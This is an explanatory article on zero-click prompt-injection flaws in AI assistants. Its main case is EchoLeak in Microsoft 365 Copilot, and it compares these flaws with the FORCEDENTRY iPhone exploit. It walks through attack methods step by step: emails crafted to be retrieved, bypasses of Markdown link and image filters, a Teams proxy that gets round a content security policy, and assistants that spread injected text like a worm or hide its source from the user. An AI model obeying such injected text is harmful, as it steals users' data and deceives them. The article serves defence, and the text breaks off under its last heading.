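# Zero-click vulnerabilities in AI-integrated software: how they differ from classic attacks and how to assess their severity

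## What is a zero-click vulnerability, and how can an AI assistant have one?

A zero-click vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker succeed without the victim clicking, opening or approving the malicious content. The term is best known from attacks on phones, but security researchers now also apply it to AI assistants, in which a language model answers a user's requests and has access to that user's data, such as email, calendar and files. The malicious content can then be ordinary prose. The assistant reads it on the user's behalf and may treat part of it as an instruction, which it carries out with the user's access rights.

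### Vulnerabilities, exploits and clicks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists many definitions of *vulnerability*, which all describe a weakness in a system, its security procedures or its controls that someone could exploit or trigger. An exploit is whatever takes advantage of that weakness, such as a program, a malformed file or, with AI assistants, a paragraph of text. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase. An AI assistant can therefore have a zero-click vulnerability even when all its code works as intended.

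Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, separate one-click from zero-click attacks by what the target has to do. Being wary gives some protection against a one-click exploit, which fails unless the target follows a link, but not against a zero-click exploit, which requires no interaction. The classic case is the phone messaging exploit. The research group Citizen Lab confirmed a recent one on an iPhone in *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026).

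The definition is less clear for AI assistants because people disagree about whether a routine request to the assistant counts as interaction. For example, a victim may never open the attacker's email, but the assistant will read it when the victim asks for a summary of the week's mail.

### How an assistant builds its input

A language model takes in text and generates a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot access anyone's mailbox. Each time a user makes a request, ordinary software around the model assembles a text, called the prompt, and passes it to the model. The prompt contains the user's request and the developer's system instructions about the assistant's role and limits, which the user normally does not see. The software also adds stored documents or messages, which it selects in a step called retrieval.

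Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In Microsoft's account of its architecture, when a user enters a prompt, Copilot searches the organisation's data for relevant material, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the prompt and this material to the model and returns the response to the user. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, the material can include emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and attachments. For users with the add-on licence, access to work data is on by default.

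Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user has permission to see. This rule keeps one employee's assistant out of another employee's private files, but it doesn't keep a stranger's email out of the prompt, because employees have permission to read their own mail.

Once the software has joined the pieces, the model receives a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts are commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as the name box of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never interpret that text as a command. Language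 models have no equivalent, because they predict the next token from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it.

Developers can mark retrieved content and train a model to give the developers' instructions priority. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but they only lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and he sees a good chance that no one will ever find a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but it is why he tells system designers to plan for a model that will sometimes follow instructions in the wrong text.

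The problem is harder with AI agents, which are AI assistants that also take actions through tools, such as sending mail or changing files. Some agents load "skills", which are packages of instructions and code, often from third parties, that teach the agent a new task. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) points out that strictly separating instructions from data is of little use against a malicious skill. The whole skill file consists of instructions, and the agent is supposed to follow most of them. The agent would have to tell good instructions from bad ones, and the difference often depends on what the user's organisation permits.

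### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this missing boundary. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model overrides or reveals the developer's instructions. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, equates this with "jailbreaking". The attacker needs access to the assistant and mostly attacks their own session.

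In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads for someone else, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no account and never interacts with the assistant directly. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model may obey that text, even though the recruiter only asked for scores.

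Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave an early demonstration of it. They described four ways to deliver the injected text. An attacker can plant it on a web page or in a document for a retrieval system to pick up, or email it to a chosen person. Email suits targeted attacks because the sender needs only an address. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text into the assistant themselves, or hide it, for instance inside an image, to make it harder to detect.

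The researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. They gave it tools to search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes between sessions. They prepared everything the tools returned, so the assistant could not reach any real system. In one scenario, an incoming email carried instructions, and the assistant looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, spreading the text like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the injected text took effect again.

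Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, the early 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat. A browser sidebar let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers placed instructions in a part of the page that people do not see. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed known jailbreak text, but it followed the same kind of text from a web page because Microsoft's filter checked only what users typed into the chat box.

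The researchers showed that the attack was possible but gave little evidence of how often it would work, since they presented worked examples rather than success rates. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests program code, was much less effective inside larger programs. Not every attack was zero-click. In one Bing Chat session, the model got a researcher playing the user to reveal a name, then urged the researcher to follow a link containing that name spelled backwards. That attack required the user to disclose information and click a link, whereas the email worm needed only an assistant that read the email and could send more.

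### One email, from arrival to answer

The path of content through an assistant is easiest to follow in a harmless example. Suppose a supplier writes to tell a project manager that a delivery has moved from Tuesday to Thursday.

1. The email lands in the manager's mailbox, and she does not open it. Anyone who knows her address could have sent it, so this is where an attacker's text would enter.
2. Something makes the assistant process the email. This event is the trigger. Here the manager asks what has changed on the project this week. In other set-ups a schedule, or the arrival of the message itself, starts the process.
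3. Retrieval searches the material that she has permission to read and selects what seems relevant: the supplier's email, the project plan and a confidential budget.
4. The software joins the system instructions, her question and the three retrieved items into one prompt. An outsider's words now sit next to the budget.
5. The model generates its output. This may be an answer, for instance that the delay will add two days of crane hire. It may also be a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that tells the surrounding software to do something, such as move a calendar entry.
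6. The software displays the answer or carries out the tool call. This is where data could leave.

Exfiltration means moving data to a place the attacker can read. An assistant can do this with a tool that sends email, but also with tools that only read. When it fetches a web address or submits a search, the request carries text to an outside server, and Greshake and colleagues noted that an injected instruction could make the assistant include the user's data in that request. Even an assistant with no tools can leak data if the program that displays its answer automatically loads images from outside addresses, as happened in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

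A zero-click theft therefore needs an input that outsiders can write to, a model that follows the outsider's text, and a channel that can send data out without the user's approval. Only the model's behaviour depends on chance. Ordinary code controls the input and the outgoing channel, so a developer can restrict them with rules that hold whatever the model generates. For example, the software can leave external email out of any prompt that also contains confidential files, or refuse to load images from unknown addresses. Such restrictions make the assistant less useful, since the manager in the earlier example wanted it to consider the supplier's email and the budget together.

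David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The supplier cannot open the budget but can write to the assistant, which can open it. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to operate the user's email account, because few people would give a stranger that access.

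The rule matters most for agents. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) cites a description of agents as systems that combine planning, tools, memory and autonomy, with limited human supervision. Each extra tool may be another way for data to leave the system, and memory can preserve an injected instruction after the original email is gone. With little supervision, there may be nobody watching when the agent does something its user never asked for.

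### How the industry labels and ranks flaws

A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, which lets vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. A separate catalogue, CWE, numbers general types of weakness, and Singh and colleagues note that prompt injection is CWE-1427. The distinction is useful with AI assistants because a vendor can close the route a CVE describes while the model remains open to prompt injection in general.

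The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that the industry body FIRST maintains, scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Security teams commonly have more known flaws than they can fix at once, so if a flaw's score is too low, they may fix a less dangerous one first.

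## How did one email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot?

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending an employee a single email. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, discovered it. The only first-hand account of how the attack worked is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* by Ravia (2025), who heads Aim Labs. Microsoft described the flaw in one sentence, which appears in GCVE's public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), as command injection in Copilot that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. Reddy and Gujral later wrote a detailed case study using only public material, without reproducing the attack. The details of the attack therefore rest on Aim Labs' account, although Microsoft confirms that the flaw existed.

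### The attacker and the employee

Reddy and Gujral set out a threat model, a list of assumptions about what the attacker and the victim can do. The attacker is an outsider who wants information from an organisation's internal files or messages. Copilot answers only signed-in employees, so the attacker, who has no account there, cannot ask it anything but can send content to the organisation, such as an email to an employee. Reddy and Gujral assume that the email gets past the usual spam filters because it is only text and has no infected attachment.

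The victim is an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally, for example to summarize recent emails. The employee does not need to open the attacker's message. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack starts when the employee asks Copilot about a subject that the message covers. Fortune's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) instead describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background and acting on the message without being asked. In Ravia's account, Copilot retrieves the email in response to a question, which supports SecurityWeek's version. The employee would have asked such a question anyway, whether or not it counts as interaction.

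The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Ravia explains this step using a common type of retrieval system, which places passages with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space and selects those closest to the user's question. An email about one subject would come up only for a narrow range of questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that covered many ordinary workplace subjects. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's retrieval works, so the researchers had to experiment. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

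### The four controls that failed

Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attacker still had to get past four controls to reach the data. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Only the first of the four controls was probabilistic.

This first control was a classifier, a separate model that checks content for injected instructions before it reaches Copilot's language model. Microsoft trains such classifiers on known attack techniques. Aim Labs' email got past the classifier because its instructions looked like requests to the recipient and it never mentioned Copilot or AI. Business emails are full of requests, so little distinguished this one from ordinary email. Ravia considers such emails very hard, though not impossible, to detect,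 and says good collections of real attacks for training classifiers are scarce.

If the other three controls had held, the attacker could have influenced Copilot's answer but not received any data. Copilot might have misled the employee or included confidential figures where they did not belong, but only the employee would have seen the answer. Microsoft calls a successful injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft or an action the user did not intend.

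The attacker needed a way to send the data out. Copilot could not send emails on its own, but it could write links in its answers, with the data added to the end of the web address. The second control was a filter meant to remove external links from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them. Those answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that has more than one way to write a link, and Microsoft's filter recognised the usual form but missed a less common one.

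With these two failures, Aim Labs already had a working one-click attack. As Reddy and Gujral point out, the data would leave only if the employee clicked the link. A cautious employee might not have clicked, although the link would have appeared in an answer from the company's own assistant, which people are more likely to trust than a stranger's email.

The researchers then replaced the link with an image. Browsers load images automatically, so they send any data in an image's address as soon as the answer appears. The third control was meant to remove external images from answers, but like the link filter, it missed those written in the less common notation. The browser still refused to load images from unknown servers, so without another bypass, the attacker would have needed the user to click the link.

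The fourth control, a content security policy, stopped the browser from loading the image. Such a policy gives the browser a website's list of trusted domains, and the browser loads content only from those. Copilot's list for images had more than two dozen entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services, and many entries covered every address under a domain. The policy was a backstop that would keep the browser from contacting the attacker's server even if an unwanted image got into an answer.

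Aim Labs got around the policy by finding a trusted service that would contact the attacker's server on the browser's behalf. The first they found was part of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The second was part of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, and required no invitation, so the attack worked without a click. The browser sent its request to Microsoft, which the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server passed the data on to the attacker.

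The last three controls were hard boundaries, meaning restrictions that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. They failed because of gaps in their rules, even though the code enforced those rules as written. The filters did not cover every way of writing a link or an image, and the policy allowed whole domains without accounting for everything the services on them could do.

Other companies have had similar trouble with lists of trusted domains, as software developer Simon Willison records in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. In a case from September 2025, the list for Salesforce's AgentForce still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data through it. In January 2026, researchers showed that Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, trusted a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. When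 a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, an attacker's email could make it submit the contents of other messages to the attacker's form.

### What the attacker could take

According to Ravia, EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, which is all the text the model is given to produce an answer. This included the earlier conversation, the documents and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. The attacker did not need to know what the files contained, because the model could pick out the sensitive parts itself.

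The amount of data at risk in any one attack therefore depended on the conversation. A question about a planned merger could bring much more valuable information into the prompt than one about annual leave. In Reddy and Gujral's illustration, the employee asks for sensitive information and the attacker receives what Copilot finds.

The employee would have had little chance of noticing the attack. Copilot can show which sources it used, and a stranger's email among them might have looked odd, but the injected text also made Copilot leave the email out. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack would have looked to the employee like only a broken link or image.

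### From discovery to disclosure

Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that his team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Gruss said Microsoft tried to fix it in April but discovered further security issues around the flaw in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs waited for the fix and published its research on 11 June, the day Microsoft released its advisory.

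Gruss said the fix took five months, a time he called very high for a flaw like this. One reason he gave was that the type of flaw was new, and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

ExploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and published the CVE for transparency. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its 14 June assessment, which is part of the GCVE entry. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Microsoft runs the service and can best see what happened on it. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so he thinks it very likely that organisations using Copilot were at risk until the fix.

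The advisory does not explain what Microsoft changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common type of link from external content. They also mention reports of new options that keep external messages out of Copilot's prompt in some situations. Microsoft accepts that some injections will get through and tries to design its products so that these do no harm.

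Reddy and Gujral also assess which defences would have stopped EchoLeak, but their answers conflict. In the text, they argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This seems right, since the attacker's email would not have reached the prompt. But in their table of defences, they mark using only internal sources by default as failing to stop zero-click data theft, and a strict content security policy as stopping it. They ran no experiments, so the table is based on their expectations, not measurements.

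### What is an "LLM scope violation"?

Aim Labs introduced the term "large language model (LLM) scope violation" for the central step of the attack. As Ravia defines it, a scope violation occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted content make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, instructions in an external email determined what the model did with the organisation's internal data.

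Goldman describes a scope violation as the model accessing or exposing data beyond what it is authorised or intended to handle. The word "authorised" is misleading here, because Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked. It lacked a rule to stop a stranger's text from controlling how it used that data. Ravia's comparison with traditional software matches David C's "confused deputy".

Ravia argues for the new term "scope violation" by comparing it with the naming of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Engineers called overflows in the area of memory known as the stack "stack overflows", and Ravia believes this precision was extremely important in developing a defence called the stack canary. A canary is a known value placed in memory, and if it has changed, the program can stop before the attack succeeds. He hopes that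 a precise name for what happened in EchoLeak will lead to similarly precise defences. Aim also has a commercial interest in the term, since it advertises a product as protection against scope violations.

Willison (2025) sees no need for the term. His comment on the day of the disclosure, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, takes its title from Ravia's post but argues that the pattern is as old as prompt injection itself, because language models have never been able to take the source of a text into account.

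Willison is right that the term does not describe a new mechanism. It may still be useful to people who build defences, because it draws attention to where a text came from. EchoLeak's email did not look malicious, but software could have recorded that it came from outside the organisation. Microsoft is researching a defence of this kind for AI agents, called FIDES. It uses information-flow control, an established technique that labels data by properties such as its source and restricts where it can go. Developers can borrow an existing technique, which suggests that they could have worked on the problem without a new name for it.

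### Was EchoLeak the first flaw of its kind?

Aim's claims about how new the attack was vary in strength. Aim Security called it "first-of-its-kind" in a press release that also announced the launch of Aim Labs. Ravia's post calls it the first practical attack on an application built on a language model, although SecurityWeek quotes Aim as calling it only "a novel practical attack". Ravia also claims more narrowly that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product that didn't rely on specific user behaviour or restrict what data the attacker could take. He accepts that earlier attacks had stolen data, but writes that they either needed the user to direct the chatbot to malicious content or strongly limited what could leak.

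Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Willison's collection of reports includes several from the preceding months:

- In December 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger announced that Anthropic had fixed a flaw in the iOS app of its assistant Claude, which could leak data through image addresses.
- In February 2025, Rehberger got Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to leak a private email address from an account to which the user had logged in.
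- In May 2025, Omer Mayraz showed that hidden text in a public software project could make GitLab's assistant, Duo, leak private code through an image.

The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) records that Rehberger and other researchers had also found ways to steal data from Copilot itself through prompt injection, and that Microsoft then patched the flaws. The filters that Aim Labs bypassed are further evidence that the method was known, since Microsoft had built them to stop data from leaving through links and images.

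Researchers had already demonstrated such attacks on real products before EchoLeak, which also contradicts Reddy and Gujral's claim that people largely considered them theoretical at the time because no breaches had been confirmed. EchoLeak has no confirmed victims either, so by that standard it would be theoretical too.

The earlier cases do not clearly disprove Ravia's narrower claim. Mayraz's attack worked when a user asked Duo to analyse the project that contained the hidden text. In another case from May 2025, the attacker posted a malicious report in a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and the user asked an AI agent to look at the project's reports. Both users directed the assistant to the attacker's text. With EchoLeak, an employee could ask about annual leave and Copilot would find the stranger's email on its own. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023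 that an incoming email could hijack an assistant, but they used a mock assistant with no access to real data.

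## How do these flaws differ from classic zero-click exploits?

FORCEDENTRY, one of the best-documented classic zero-click exploits, infected iPhones in 2021 through Apple's iMessage service. It relied on a coding error in a program that reads image files, and Apple corrected the error. EchoLeak relied on a language model following instructions in an email, and Microsoft's fixes made that behaviour less dangerous but did not end it. Most other differences between the two kinds of flaw follow from this one.

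### How FORCEDENTRY worked

In March 2021, Citizen Lab examined a Saudi activist's phone and found that someone had hacked it with Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group sells to governments. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that Citizen Lab later re-examined a backup of the phone and found files that had arrived immediately before the hack. Their names ended in ".gif", the ending for short looping animations, but they were other types of file. Citizen Lab sent them to Apple on 7 September. Six days later, Apple confirmed that they exploited an unknown flaw and released an update for iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches. Citizen Lab believes the exploit had been in use since at least February.

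Beer and Groß worked out how the exploit took control. The attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username. Before showing a message that contained an animation, iMessage prepared the animation to play in a loop. The code ignored the file's name, guessed its real format and passed it to a parser, a program that reads files of that format. A stranger could therefore send data to more than 20 image parsers, including one for a format that office scanners used to compress black-and-white pages.

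That parser contained an integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it and wraps around to a small value. The parser reserved memory based on the small value, then wrote much more data than would fit, overwriting neighbouring memory.

An overflow like this would normally just crash the program. To do more, the attackers had to run calculations on the phone, but the image format has no scripting language. So they assembled more than 70,000 of its drawing commands into what was effectively a small computer, which could search the phone's memory and do arithmetic. Beer and Groß considered it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen.

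The parser also ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised program can reach. The exploit's second stage escaped the sandbox without corrupting any memory. It combined existing features of Apple's software in a way their designers had not intended, and Beer and Groß found the line between feature and vulnerability unclear.

### The differences, point by point

| | FORCEDENTRY | EchoLeak and similar AI flaws |
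|---|---|---|
| Cause | A coding error in a parser | A model that treats data as instructions |
| Attacker's skill | Expert control of a phone's memory | Persuasive prose and knowledge of the product's defences |
| Repeatability | Near-deterministic once the attacker has tuned the exploit | Probabilistic |
| Access gained | Code execution on the phone | The assistant's existing permissions |
| Traces | Files, crashes and leftover records on the phone | The message itself and the provider's logs |
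| Repair | A patch that removes the bug | Changes that block one route |

The contrast in cause applies best to FORCEDENTRY's first stage. Its second stage looks more like an AI flaw, because much of the software worked as designed. AI attacks can also depend on ordinary coding errors, such as the gaps in Microsoft's link and image filters.

Classic zero-click exploits take much more skill than attacks on AI agents, but the gap may be shrinking. Beer and Groß write that NSO's capabilities rival those once thought to belong to only a handful of states. An attacker who targets an AI agent can describe the desired result in plain language and leave the technical details to the model. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies web pages that make agents leak data, points out that such an attacker doesn't need to know the format of the requests the agent sends. But with EchoLeak, Aim's team had to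 learn how Copilot worked and get past its defences, as well as write the text.

AI is making classic exploits easier to develop. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how three people working part-time with AI help built a chain of exploits against a web browser. They found the first flaw in early March 2026 and demonstrated the full chain on Windows in early May. The researcher who found the flaws had almost no experience with browsers. This is a reason not to assume that classic exploits will stay out of reach for small groups, though it doesn't show that the same team could have built FORCEDENTRY.

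In Calif's account, the first version of the exploit was less reliable than the team wanted, but a couple more weeks of occasional work brought its reliability to roughly 100%. An attacker can practise a classic exploit like this against a copy of the same software until it works almost every time. An attacker can also practise against an AI assistant, but the victim's prompt will contain different documents, and the model may respond differently even to the same prompt. The attacker can make up for this by trying again. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the attack success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% for a hundred.

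FORCEDENTRY gave its operators code execution, meaning they could run their own programs on the phone. Injected text lets an attacker do only what the assistant can already do, which varies by product. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. If one of those tools runs code, the difference largely disappears. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists an example from August 2026, in which injected text could bypass the consent step for a command-running tool in an Amazon software package for agents.

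FORCEDENTRY tried to hide its traces by deleting the file that had delivered it. Investigators still had the copies in the backup, 27 of which had crashed part of the phone's software. The spyware had also removed some entries from a database on the phone but left others that referred to them. Marczak and colleagues had seen this mistake only in Pegasus, which helped them attribute the attack to NSO.

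A prompt injection can work without crashing anything or installing a program. The email that carried it may stay in the mailbox, but it looks like any other email and doesn't prove that a model followed its instructions. A record of what the model read, what it generated and which tools it used is better evidence. David C recommends keeping such logs and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. For a hosted product like Copilot, however, much of this evidence is on the provider's servers, so a victim can't hand it to an independent laboratory the way the activist handed over a phone.

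Repairs differ because only classic zero-click flaws have a faulty line of code to correct. Apple fixed the parser bug that FORCEDENTRY exploited, moved the handling of animations into a stricter sandbox, and restricted the features that the attack's second stage had used. Researchers at the security company Trellix studied that second stage and found a new class of bugs in Apple's systems that these first changes had not fixed. Bugs similar to the parser flaw also kept appearing. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later iMessage attack that used a flaw in another image format, WebP. Google released a fix for its Chrome browser five days after WebP's developers posted their first proposed fix.

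Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that vendors of AI assistants promptly fixed almost all the data-theft flaws that researchers had reported in their products, usually by blocking the channel through which data left. The model could still follow a stranger's instructions, so a new channel would make the theft possible again. Training a model to resist such instructions helps, but MITRE's *CWE-1427* advises developers to run each test several times and to test again whenever the model changes.

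### The confused deputy problem

Security engineers called part of this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there.

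The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The customer did not have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy argues that the failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to specify which it was using. Checking for forbidden file names would have been unreliable, since the directory held other sensitive files and some customers had good reasons to write there. His solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and no customer could supply one for the billing records.

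AI agents recreate the problem in a form that is harder to solve. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards this request to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service checks the finance agent's credentials, finds them valid and pays. It cannot detect that the request began with a stranger's email.

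Hardy's compiler received the file name in a separate field, so the operating system could have checked whose authority applied to it. In an agent, the stranger's request is part of the same text as the user's, and the model's response to it is probabilistic. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He thinks developers can mitigate a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact of a confused language model.

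Researchers define the term differently for agents, which affects the fix they would recommend. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits it to cases where the signed-in user lacks a permission that the agent has, such as when an employee gets an agent to reveal everyone's salaries. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions prevents this kind of failure, but Copilot already had that limit and EchoLeak still worked. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term more broadly to cases, including EchoLeak, where injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal.

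### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an agent could be used to steal data in this way. He published it on 16 June 2025, five days after the EchoLeak disclosure. He argues that an agent is dangerous if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

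An ordinary email program also stores private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send data out. That is normally safe because the program displays a stranger's words without acting on them, and an attacker needs something like FORCEDENTRY's parser bug to change that. A product that uses a language model is built to act on words, so the same combination makes theft possible even without a coding error.

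The test is most useful to people who assemble agents themselves. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Each tool may be safe on its own, but no single vendor is responsible for the combination. GitHub's official MCP server had all three capabilities in one tool. It could read reports that anyone could file in a public project, access private code and publish changes.

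Willison doesn't trust products that claim to detect attacks in such a set-up. He writes that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would be a failure in web security, since attackers can keep looking for one that gets through. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether. This is hard to do, because an assistant that handles email meets the first two conditions as soon as it opens the inbox. The rule also covers only data theft. The agent in the invoice example could make a fraudulent payment without revealing any private data, so an agent that passes Willison's test may still do serious harm.

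### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection because, in his view, both arise when a program mixes trusted and untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues place both in a larger family of flaws that confuse data with control. That family includes buffer overflows, so FORCEDENTRY and EchoLeak are also related at this level of description. Flaws in this family differ in whether anyone has found a way to keep control and data apart.

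Databases can use grammar to separate commands from data. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. With a parameterised query, the website first sends the database the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses the command, fixing its structure, before the surname fills the placeholder. Whatever characters the surname contains, the database can only compare it with stored names.

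A prompt has no such placeholder. The model was trained to follow instructions wherever they appear, and natural language has no grammar that distinguishes commands from content. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others showing that current models don't separate the two well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixes this. Complete separation might not be desirable, because if a supplier writes "please confirm the new delivery date", the manager may want her assistant to draft the confirmation.

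David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because developers who do so may expect an equally complete fix and build products that depend on it. He also worries about the timing, because companies are now adding language models to their products much as they once added databases to websites. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites, and it took a decade of data leaks for practices to improve.

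The two differ less clearly in how much damage they can do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) contrasts SQL injection, whose effects usually stay within the database, with prompt injection, whose effects depend on the application's privileges and tools. But David C notes that SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code on the database server, so the difference in damage is one of degree.

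Narisetty and colleagues still draw a lesson from SQL injection, which developers solved by changing the structure of queries after attempts to recognise malicious ones had fallen short. Nobody can yet build that structure into a model, so the researchers favour putting it around the model, in ordinary code that controls which actions an agent may take. One such system, CaMeL, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections succeeded within the limits its designers had set. Narisetty and colleagues caution that these systems have mostly been tested against fixed sets of attacks, and that earlier defences that did well on such tests later failed against attackers who adapted to them.

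### The case for treating prompt injection as a web flaw

Others see prompt injection as a continuation of familiar web flaws. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, files prompt injection (CWE-1427) under command injection, a much older weakness in which a program passes unchecked input to a system that executes commands. MITRE recommends cleaning the input and rates this measure's effectiveness as "High".

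MITRE's example shows when that rating is justified. A program asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds instructions to one of the entry numbers. The program can prevent this by accepting only text in the form of a CWE number. The same check wouldn't work for an assistant that reads email, because emails have no fixed form. MITRE acknowledges that a model often can't tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones, and adds that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause and need a different CWE. GCVE lists only 19 flaws with the label so far.

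Singh and colleagues argue more fully for continuity in their survey of 105 studies. They compare attacks by how the malicious input enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it crosses and what results. On these criteria, they liken prompt injection to SQL injection and to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in another visitor's browser. In each case, untrusted data ends up working as an instruction. They accept that the older attacks exploit syntax while prompt injection exploits meaning, and they agree with David C that separating data from instructions in natural language is an unsolved problem.

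The argument is strongest where a model sits in front of older technology. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) studies chatbots that turn a user's question into a database query. An outsider can ask in plain language for something harmful, and the model writes the SQL. Parameterised queries offer little protection if the model writes the whole command, but restricting the database account's permissions, another long-standing precaution, still helps. In the paper's set-up, the chatbot's account could read every table and run any kind of statement. Limiting it to reading a few tables would have prevented much of the damage.

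Web security therefore has good ways to protect the software around a model, including three of the four controls that failed in EchoLeak, but no equally good way to protect the model itself. The term "command injection" reasonably describes what the attacker achieved, but it can mislead customers into thinking that the vendor has removed the cause.

### What the two kinds share

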